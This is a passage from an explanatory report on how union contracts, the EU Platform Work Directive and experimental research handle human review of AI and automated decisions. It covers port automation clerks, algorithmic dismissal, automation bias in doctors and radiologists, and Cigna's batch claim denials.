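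That round did add minimum staffing for terminals that introduce automated equipment. Remote crane operators work in pairs, two to a console. A terminal needs at least two pairs when it is handling ships, trains or trucks, and two more pairs when it runs more than one of these operations at once. The operators must work at the terminal, so an employer can't move them to an office in another city.

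The ILWU-PMA minimums depend on which operations are running, not on the number of automated cranes. A terminal that added cranes to its yard wouldn't necessarily have to add operators, so each operator might have more machines to supervise. The East Coast rule prevents this at the busiest times. The ILWU-PMA minimums also don't apply to four existing terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, which keep their own local agreements, even if those terminals expand their use of automated equipment.

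### Clerks who correct the machines

Some West Coast clerks have a job much closer to human review of AI. The contract calls them Automation Clerks. They monitor automated equipment and handle "exceptions", the cases the system can't handle by itself, such as when a crane fails to set a container down or its path is blocked. A terminal needs at least four of these clerks when it is working one ship, moving cargo in the yard and receiving trucks. Employers can't make them do other clerks' work at the same time, which protects some of their attention. But four is the minimum for the whole terminal, regardless of how many alerts the machines produce.

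Other clerks, at least two for each ship, have to resolve any exceptions from the OCR cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras read 1,000 containers, fail to read 20 and misread five without flagging them. The clerks will deal with the 20, but the OCR rule doesn't require them to check the five. They might still find some of those, since the contract also gives clerks the job of verifying cargo. At an East Coast gate, a clerk would have to look at all 1,000 and so could catch the five, though she may stop looking closely after hundreds of correct readings.

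The older ILWU-PMA framework also reserves corrections for clerks. Each container terminal must have a control center where clerks make any changes to data within their area of work. But they don't retype information that the system already has unless the employer asks them to. Retyping might occasionally have led a clerk to notice an error, but it would also have given her many chances to make one, so dropping it may have improved accuracy as well as saving time.

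The framework makes it easier for the union to accept such a change because it guarantees registered clerks an opportunity to work five days a week until they retire. In return, employers may end tasks that technology has made unnecessary. An employer can therefore drop a pointless check without dismissing the clerk who did it, and the union doesn't have to defend every check to protect a job.

Disputes under these rules can still be mainly about who does the work. At the automated Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles, the union went to arbitration over codes that help plan where containers go in the yard. It argued that applying and removing the codes was part of directing cargo and therefore belonged to clerks. ILWU Local 63's *Local 63 Wins Yard Planning Arbitration at APMT Pier 400* reports that the arbitrator agreed in November 2025, and that clerks would receive pay for the work they had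 lost. The union's summary doesn't mention any errors in the codes. The ruling gave clerks control over part of an automated operation, but they may or may not make better decisions than whoever applied the codes before.

### Output figures and safety

The best-known figures on automated terminals measure output and paid hours, not safety. PMA cites a study co-authored by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 44 percent more containers than the others during the pandemic supply-chain crisis. Paid union hours at the automated terminals also grew more than twice as much as at the others between 2015 and 2021. These figures support the employers' claim that automation can bring in more cargo and work, but a terminal that handles more containers could also drop or misplace more of them.

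The PMA factsheet gives no accident or error rates for either kind of terminal. Injury figures alone could mislead, because a terminal that takes people out of the yard may have fewer injuries even if its cranes make more mistakes. A fair test of the one-operator rule would compare injuries, collisions and misplaced containers per thousand lifts at terminals with similar cranes but different numbers of operators. Terminals could collect much of this data during the trials and audits that the East Coast contract allows.

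## What contracts say about AI decisions on the workers themselves

Automation Clerks in West Coast ports correct a machine's mistakes about containers, but when software rates a clerk's own work, sets her shifts or recommends her dismissal, a manager usually checks the result. Her union wants someone to reconsider the decision, and a way to challenge that person if they just agree with the software.

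Mistaken decisions about workers seem to be common in app-based work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often software makes mistakes in a unionized warehouse or office.

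In most American contracts, a just-cause rule covers discipline and dismissal, but not a bad shift, a mediocre rating or a lost promotion. For those, a union needs a separate term, such as a seniority rule for choosing shifts or a right to dispute monitoring data. Job applicants usually aren't in the bargaining unit yet, so a contract protects them even less, and some unions have turned to legislation. Rodriguez's *Making AI Work for Labor* describes a New York bill that would regulate AI tools used in hiring and promotion and require human oversight of their output. DC 37, a union of public employees in New York City, supports the bill, which was still in committee in early 2026.

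### Confirming a decision and deciding again

Contract language on these decisions often takes one of two forms, which can lead to very different reviews. The weaker form bans decisions that software makes alone. CUPE, a Canadian public-sector union, includes a ban on decisions "based only on automated processing" in its checklist for negotiators, *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*. An employer can comply with such a ban by giving a person some part in the decision. Ben Green raises this objection to similar laws.

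The stronger form requires a person to consider the evidence afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The reviewer goes back to the original records, hears from the worker and reaches their own conclusion without presuming that the software was right.

Suppose software recommends a warning for a warehouse worker whose scanner was idle for 40 minutes. Under the weaker rule, a supervisor can approve the warning after checking that the figure is accurate and over the limit. He would be following the rule correctly even if the worker had stopped only because the conveyor belt broke down. Under the stronger rule, he would have to ask her what happened and look at the maintenance log. That might take an hour instead of a minute, so an employer with hundreds of alerts a week has a good reason to resist the stronger rule.

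CUPE's checklist also includes a right to "a human review", which could mean either. A union that wants a fresh decision should probably specify which records the reviewer must examine, whether the worker may speak, and whether the reviewer may be the manager who made the original decision. It could also ask that the reviewer write down their own view before seeing the software's score, which Green thinks helps.

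### A driver, a camera and one minute of review

A hypothetical dismissal shows how these rules work alongside just cause. A camera in a delivery van sends clips to software that looks for drivers using their phones, and the software flags one driver. A manager opens the alert and confirms it a minute later. The company dismisses the driver, and her union files a grievance.

If the contract bans only automated decisions, the company can point to the manager's confirmation and will probably win on that clause. If the contract requires a fresh review, the record of that one minute helps the union, although a minute is long enough to watch a ten-second clip. Under just cause, the company has to prove to the arbitrator both that the driver used her phone and that she deserved to lose her job for it. The manager's confirmation adds very little to that proof if he looked only at the alert.

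American arbitrators often use some version of seven tests that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s. The company would have little trouble with the first two, since a ban on phones is reasonable and most drivers know they could be fired for breaking it. It would have more trouble showing that it investigated fairly before it punished the driver, because nobody asked for her account. She might have been holding the scanner that the company gave her.

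The company also needs solid evidence. If it kept the clip and the clip clearly shows a phone at her ear, the company may well win despite the hasty review, or the arbitrator may reduce the penalty. If it kept only the alert, it would have to show that the alert is reliable, and a high accuracy figure from the vendor wouldn't be enough to prove that.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the software checks 10,000 clips, and drivers are using phones in 100 of them. It catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 99, or 1 percent, of the other 9,900. The vendor can truthfully claim 99 percent accuracy, but only 95 of the 194 alerts, or 49 percent, are correct. Arbitrators commonly ask whether a charge is more likely true than not, and some require stronger proof for a dismissal. On these numbers, an alert without supporting evidence would not meet even the lower standard.

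The remaining tests concern equal treatment and whether the penalty fits the offense and the driver's record. The software may help the union here, because it flags other drivers too. American employers generally have to give a union information relevant to a grievance, so the union can ask how many other drivers the software flagged and what happened to them. The company might object that some of the data belongs to the vendor. If managers had only warned most of the other flagged drivers, the dismissal would be hard to defend.

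An arbitrator who rules for the driver can order the company to take her back, usually with some or all of her lost pay. Just cause therefore gives her something close to a fresh review by a person who doesn't work for the company, even if the contract never mentions AI. But the review may come months later, and a union is unlikely to take every small warning to arbitration. A string of unchallenged warnings from the software can help the company justify a dismissal.

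The manager has much less protection than the driver. American labor law doesn't give supervisors the right to bargain through a union, so he probably works at will. If his bosses count how many alerts he rejects, he has a reason to confirm doubtful ones.

### The Danish cleaning agreement

Hilfr, a Danish platform through which households hire cleaners, agreed to unusually detailed terms on algorithms with 3F, the United Federation of Danish Workers. Under Hilfr and 3F's *Collective agreement* (2024), workers could challenge algorithmic decisions before union, labor-law and civil-law bodies "as if they had been made by a human". The Danish original, *Overenskomst 2024* (2024), is slightly stronger because it adds that workers must be able to do so unhindered.

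Any algorithmic decision that significantly affected a cleaner also had to come with a full statement of reasons, covering the facts, the assessments and how Hilfr weighed them. Without that statement the decision was invalid, so a cleaner could defeat it without proving it was wrong.

The agreement made Hilfr answer for the result of the decision but did not require anyone there to review it. Ilsøe and Bjerre explain in *Collective bargaining on Danish cleaning platforms* that Hilfr, as an employer, is responsible for every management decision, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. If a cleaner brings a case, the company must set out the facts behind the decision and how it was reached. Ilsøe and Bjerre think this also helps Hilfr, because clear rules on its right to manage make it easier to assign work by algorithm.

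The agreement treated deleting a cleaner's profile as dismissal. Hilfr had to tell her in writing first and have an objective justification, a standard close to just cause. Except for gross misconduct, it also had to give her two weeks' notice in her first six months and two months' notice after that. During the notice period it couldn't alter her profile in a way that reduced her bookings, so it couldn't get around the rule by making her hard for customers to find.

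The rule that made unexplained decisions invalid applied only to algorithmic decisions, which left a possible gap. The agreement mentioned separately that algorithms may supply estimates for people to use in their own decisions. If a manager approved a recommendation in a minute, Hilfr could argue that a person had decided. The gap would matter less for a dismissal, which required full reasons in any case, than for a decision that left a cleaner with less work. According to Ilsøe and Bjerre, the platform's algorithms give more exposure to profiles with good reviews. A cleaner who lost bookings that way could still rely on another clause, which promised "equal and fair access to customers for all employees".

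3F also had some control over changes to the system. The agreement was based on Hilfr's business model at the time, and Hilfr needed the union's consent to make significant changes to the underlying conditions that affected employees. For example, if Hilfr had wanted to assign jobs automatically instead of letting customers choose a cleaner, 3F could probably have claimed a veto. An arbitrator would have settled any dispute over whether the change was significant.

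Few people have had the chance to use these rights. Ilsøe and Bjerre report that Hilfr has about 40 workers, only a few of them union members, and say it is too early to judge the agreement's overall impact. Many of the cleaners come from South America, and not all speak Danish. The agreement required Hilfr to communicate with foreign workers in a language they could understand, including about dismissal, but Ilsøe and Bjerre warn that language barriers could keep some of them from using 3F's online club, where they can seek advice. The 2024 agreement ran until March 2025, and Hilfr and 3F's *Overenskomst 2025* (2025) covers the period to 2028.

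### A letter in Toronto, and what other unions want

United Steelworkers Local 1998, which represents more than 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto, came close to striking in the fall of 2026, mainly over job security. The contract they ratified includes a letter of intent on AI, according to *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026). In Wexler's paraphrase, the letter recognizes a need to ensure that the university uses human judgment to review employment decisions.

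That could cover hiring and evaluation as well as discipline, so it is broader than just-cause protection. But the letter only recognizes a need and does not promise to meet it. A lab assistant who received a poor automated evaluation could ask for a person to review it, and the university could reply that her supervisor already had. Feyisama Adara, who was on the union's bargaining team, called the letter a "first point on the board" and expects the subject to come up again. Kaiser Permanente's unions won only notice of new AI tools that monitor performance.

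Unions' model language goes much further than these agreed terms. CUPE's checklist would bar any use of AI in discipline and dismissal. It would also let the union file a grievance if it suspected a system was biased, and the employer would have to stop using the system until an arbitrator cleared it. Usually the employer carries on while a grievance is pending. Employers would probably fight this change hard, since a suspicion would be enough to shut down a system.

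ISEA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology (AI) in Education*, a model contract article from a teachers' union in Iowa, would prohibit AI unless the union agrees to it. Before adopting any, the two sides would have to run a pilot and establish policies that prevent AI from harming employees in evaluation, discipline or layoffs. Franklin's *Professor Claude?* (2026) reports that unions at the University of Pittsburgh were still negotiating in September 2026 for protection against AI teachers and evaluators.

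### The European Union's standard for human oversight

European law now sets a more complete standard than any of these contracts. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organize work such as food delivery, ride-hailing and cleaning. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees. They don't cover an ordinary warehouse, even if it uses the same software to rate its staff.

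Article 10 requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions. The people who do this work must have the competence, training and authority it requires, including authority to override decisions, and protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing it. By contrast, an American delivery company could fire a manager for rejecting too many alerts, even if its drivers had an excellent contract.

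The directive doesn't specify how many people are sufficient. If each overseer had to handle 400 alerts a shift, a union could argue that the platform needed more overseers, but a court or regulator would have to decide what the limit is. Hilfr's 2024 agreement had no staffing, training or protection rules for overseers, and neither Wexler's account of the Toronto letter nor CUPE's checklist mentions a minimum number of reviewers.

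The same article requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. This goes beyond a right to appeal because the person has to decide before the worker loses her income. But the directive doesn't specify what evidence that person must examine. Its rules on training and protection also may not apply to that person, since they cover people whose function is "oversight and evaluation". A platform might argue that a manager who approves suspensions has a different function.

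The directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions. A platform therefore can't escape the rules just by having a manager approve the software's recommendation, as it could under a ban on "solely" automated decisions.

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation after a decision and talk to a contact person who has the training and authority for that role. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She or her representative can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, well-supported reply within two weeks, which is much faster than most arbitration. The article is titled "Human review", but it doesn't require a different person to conduct the review or to reconsider the evidence afresh, so the manager who made the original decision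 could reply with a careful defense of it.

Reviewing cases one at a time can also miss a fault in the rule itself. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 Bologna court ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system cut riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. A manager who checked one rider's record might have found it accurate. The directive addresses this by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent more such decisions, including, where appropriate, changing the system or ending its use.

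A union can still bargain for stronger protections, because Article 11 does not affect disciplinary and dismissal procedures in collective agreements, and the directive lets member states allow agreements that are more favorable to workers. A union could keep its arbitration procedure and add a fresh review by someone who took no part in the original decision.

### Which countries met the deadline

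Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only four did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

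A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline usually can't sue a platform for breaking Article 10, though she may have rights under other laws. In August 2026, before the deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

Denmark was one of eight countries that had not published a draft law to implement the directive by December 1, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Yet Ilsøe and Bjerre report that two terms from Hilfr's first agreement helped inspire the directive's rules on algorithms. These were the notice period before the platform deletes a profile and the right to have offensive comments removed. Hilfr, a small cleaning company, and a union agreed to both terms in 2018, eight years before the deadline for implementing the directive.

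## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The European directive gives platform overseers authority, training and protection from dismissal, but they can still miss wrong decisions. Researchers have tested how often people catch AI errors, mostly in medicine, and in many of the studies people did poorly. Even a fairly good reviewer can do more harm than good if the AI rarely makes mistakes, because the reviewer may overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones.

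### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of an AI system's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and falsely overrides a share *w* of the outputs that were right. The errors left after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

Final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software summarizes 1,000 patient charts and gets 5 percent of them wrong. A nurse who reviews the summaries corrects 60 percent of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the good summaries. She fixes 30 of the 50 bad summaries and spoils 19 of the 950 good ones, so her review lowers the number wrong from 50 to 39. Then the hospital buys software that gets only 2 percent wrong. At the same rates, she fixes 12 of the 20 bad summaries but spoils about 20 of the 980 good ones, so her review raises the number wrong from 20 to about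 28.

| AI errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors the nurse corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Review lowers the error rate only if *e* is higher than *w*/(*w* + *d*), which is about 3.2 percent for this nurse. If she caught every error but still spoiled 2 percent of the good summaries, the threshold would fall only to about 2 percent. If she caught the same share of errors as now but spoiled only 0.5 percent of the good summaries, it would fall to about 0.8 percent. A reviewer like her would therefore improve the results more by learning to leave good summaries unchanged than by learning to catch every error.

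The formula counts all errors as equally harmful, but they usually aren't. A nurse who overlooks a missing drug may do much more harm than one who adds an unnecessary line to a correct summary. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a false override, this nurse's review would be worthwhile until the software's error rate fell to about 0.3 percent. For a warning about a dangerous infection, a false override might do more harm than a missed error, and the threshold would rise.

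The formula also assumes that she checks every output, that her corrections are right, and that *d* and *w* stay the same as the software improves, which they probably won't. The errors that remain may be harder to see, and a reviewer who finds one a month may stop looking carefully. On the other hand, she may come to trust the software and override it less often.

A contract, however, can keep the same rule for years. The screenwriters' and East Coast dockworkers' contracts both run until 2030. If a newsroom agreed to a sign-off rule when its software got 5 percent of articles wrong, the rule would still apply after the error rate fell to 1 percent. At that rate, a reviewer like this nurse would more than double the number of errors. An override right is more flexible, because a nurse can leave most outputs alone and step in only when she has strong evidence. Neither side can know when review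 has stopped helping unless someone measures all three numbers, and few of the clauses require any testing.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Researchers often estimate *d* by planting errors in AI output and counting how many people fix them. None of the studies described here tested a union contract, so they can show how well people review AI output but not whether a contract improves their reviewing.

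A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues tested a review step similar to a newsroom's sign-off rule. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each saw 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it, but on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty ones, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

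These doctors corrected about a third of the faulty drafts. The summary doesn't include how many good drafts they spoiled, but if it was 2 percent, their review would reduce errors overall only when more than about 6 percent of drafts were wrong. In the experiment, 22 percent were wrong, so review would have been well worth having, but most of the faulty replies would still have reached patients.

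Doctors can also make mistakes when consulting the AI is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

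In one trial, physicians who got error-free AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which had errors planted in the advice. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

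An older experiment, from 2023, found an even larger effect among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

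Experience clearly helped, which supports the unions' argument for keeping skilled people in charge. But even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The researchers also made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't predict how many cancers radiologists would miss in an ordinary clinic.

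The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to fix mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. An employer could therefore weaken a review without breaking the contract, for instance by letting an editor approve an article with one click but requiring her to fill out a form to reject it.

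In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), the number of edits experts made to scientific writing depended on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. The paper also cites German experiments in which people rated identical thesis texts lower when they were labeled as AI-written. An AI label shown only to editors might therefore lead them to change sentences that were fine, as well as to look harder for mistakes.

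### Whether experts do better at their own jobs

Unions would object that many of these tests put people in artificial situations, and some evidence supports them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for automation bias, of which nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether someone would commit another crime. The four that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, as did three others that found only weak signs of it.

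The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI properly. A nurse treating a patient has much stronger reasons to do so. Still, thirteen studies are not many, and the doctors in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors while doing a familiar part of their job. Expertise probably reduces the number of missed errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Evidence from real clinics is less discouraging but also less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted some consultations and not others. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how doctors recorded the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and they take this as evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who barely read the chatbot's report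 would have produced the same result, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

### When reviewers trust the AI too little

Tests with planted errors measure how often reviewers believe bad advice, but *w* depends on how often they reject good advice. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model working alone outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team did the study, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

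Results were best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, its advice made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. His plan would conflict with a clause requiring a person to check every result, and it would work only if the AI's confidence were a good indicator of its accuracy.

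A 2024 trial with 50 physicians found a similar pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use a language model scored a median of 76 percent on written cases, against 74 percent for those who had only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Access to the model barely improved the physicians' scores, either because they rejected its answers or because they didn't know how to prompt it.

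Both groups of doctors were diagnosing patients with the AI's help, which isn't quite the same as approving its output. The results also don't measure how often nurses wrongly override bedside alerts. But they make it risky to assume that *w* is small.

### Explanations, training and deciding first

National Nurses United wants language models to explain their recommendations, but Green cites experiments in which explanations backfired. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports similar results and adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A link to the original order in the chart may therefore help a nurse more than a paragraph of reasoning, because she can check an AI summary against the order in a few seconds.

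Explanations may be better at changing how evenly people treat others. In the experiment described in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants received advice from an AI and decided whether to grant parole. As the title indicates, explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer. But a parole officer could treat two groups equally and still miss many of the AI's errors in both, so this isn't evidence that explanations raise *d*.

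Training does not seem to be enough either. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on a comparison of earlier trials, that doctors may gain more from AI after training. Training could well help them make better use of correct advice and still leave them vulnerable to the AI's errors.

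Another idea, which Green favors, is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. One group saw the AI's analysis of a written case first. The other wrote its own answers first and could change them after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the AI also produced a comparison of its analysis and the physician's, with criticisms of each.

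Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85 percent, those who decided first scored 82 percent, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75 percent. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percent better on final diagnoses and next steps.

This doesn't settle whether deciding first helps a reviewer catch mistakes. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice. If they had, the physicians who committed to an answer first might have scored higher than the others.

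The physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI's, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 percent when the AI did. A hospital that wanted two independent opinions would have to keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both had finished.

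*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public responded to wrong advice. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups switched to a wrong recommendation at most 9 percent of the time. That is far better than the radiologists did, perhaps partly because the participants had committed to an answer first, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice when the AI leaves something out, such as the drug missing from Jeff Breslin's hand-off.

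### Mammograms in Sweden and simulated cases at Microsoft

Two large medical studies published in 2026 seem to conflict. In one, doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it, while in the other, AI did much better than doctors.

The first is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other kind, AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

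In a screening trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it. Both groups cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, so the extra detection did not come from more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI did not make the rate substantially worse.

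The trial is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together in an ordinary screening program. But it tested the whole arrangement at once, with no group of scans read by AI alone. The detection rates also don't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, how often it corrected them, or how much they gained from the sorting. A union could cite the trial to argue for keeping radiologists, and an employer could cite it to argue for using fewer, since the AI also reduced their reading workload.

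The AI's sorting of scans is probably the most useful part for anyone writing a contract. It gave some scans more human attention than others, whereas a sign-off rule usually requires the same check of every output. The risk is that the AI will wrongly send a difficult scan to only one reader. Gommers and colleagues tested for this indirectly by following the women for up to two years to see whether cancers had been missed.

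Microsoft's study, published in Science in October 2026, did not include human review of the AI. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from The New England Journal of Medicine in a simulation, asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of them. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

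If a physician overruled MAI-DxO every time she disagreed with it, the final answers would all be her own, and accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83 percent to 36 percent. But she might recognize that a diagnosis was wrong even if she could not have found the right one unaided, perhaps because it failed to explain one of the symptoms. Since the system was wrong in 17 percent of the hard cases, her review would improve the results if the share of wrong answers she corrected was more than about five times the share of right answers she rejected. The study doesn't show whether any physician could do that.

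The physicians also worked individually, without the specialists they might consult in a hospital, and a simulation can't show what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That should give a better idea of how accurate the system is in practice, but to find out whether human review improves its accuracy, the researchers would have to let some physicians see and change its answers.

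### Time per case

Even a skilled reviewer can't catch errors in work she doesn't have time to check. If the editor who must approve 400 AI summaries in a shift has seven hours, and a proper check takes six minutes, she can check 70 summaries and has to approve the other 330 unread. An error rate of 5 percent would put 20 errors in the batch. If she reviews as well as the nurse, she can expect to correct about two errors and introduce about one, so readers would see roughly 19 mistakes instead of 20.

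The publisher would need six editors, working 40 hours in total, to check all 400 properly. Together they would correct 12 errors and add about eight, leaving 16. The same sign-off rule could apply in both cases. If the editor instead spread her seven hours evenly, she would have 63 seconds for each summary and would probably catch much less than 60 percent of the errors she saw.

The trials mostly gave people more time than that. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. The Pakistani physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes and were still misled by planted errors, so ample time doesn't guarantee a good review. But the favorable results come from people who had time to think about each case, and an employer can't assume the same results from reviewers who get a tenth of that time.

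AI can also create work that takes time away from checking its output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health workers at a large New York City health system used only 19.4 percent of the replies that AI drafted to patients' messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that never got a reply. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI drafts often create more editing than they save. Managers who expect the software to save time may give each doctor more messages just when each message needs more care.

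Human review can be very brief. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system the health insurer Cigna used to flag mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests the company considered acceptable for it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but former employees said Cigna's doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

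Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. The system was a fairly simple matching program, not a modern AI model, but a doctor has no more chance of catching an advanced model's errors in 1.2 seconds.

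At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed a target of four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. One Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors for two months.

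One Cigna medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At four minutes each, that would have taken her more than 8,000 hours, and January and February have only 1,416. She denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside doctor who read the medical record overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal such a denial.

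A contract that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed what Cigna did. A daily limit on the claims each doctor could sign would have forced Cigna to hire more doctors or deny fewer claims, but none of the hospital or newsroom clauses includes one.

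## Whether union protection changes what reviewers do

A hospital nurse might risk her job by rejecting an AI's answer, while participants in most experiments on human review face no such risk. Unions argue that protecting her from dismissal makes her a better reviewer. This is true only if she becomes more willing to object because her employer can't easily punish her for it, her union gives her information and training that help her object in the right cases, and the union's power to file a grievance makes it harder for her employer to ignore her.

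### Where the argument could fail

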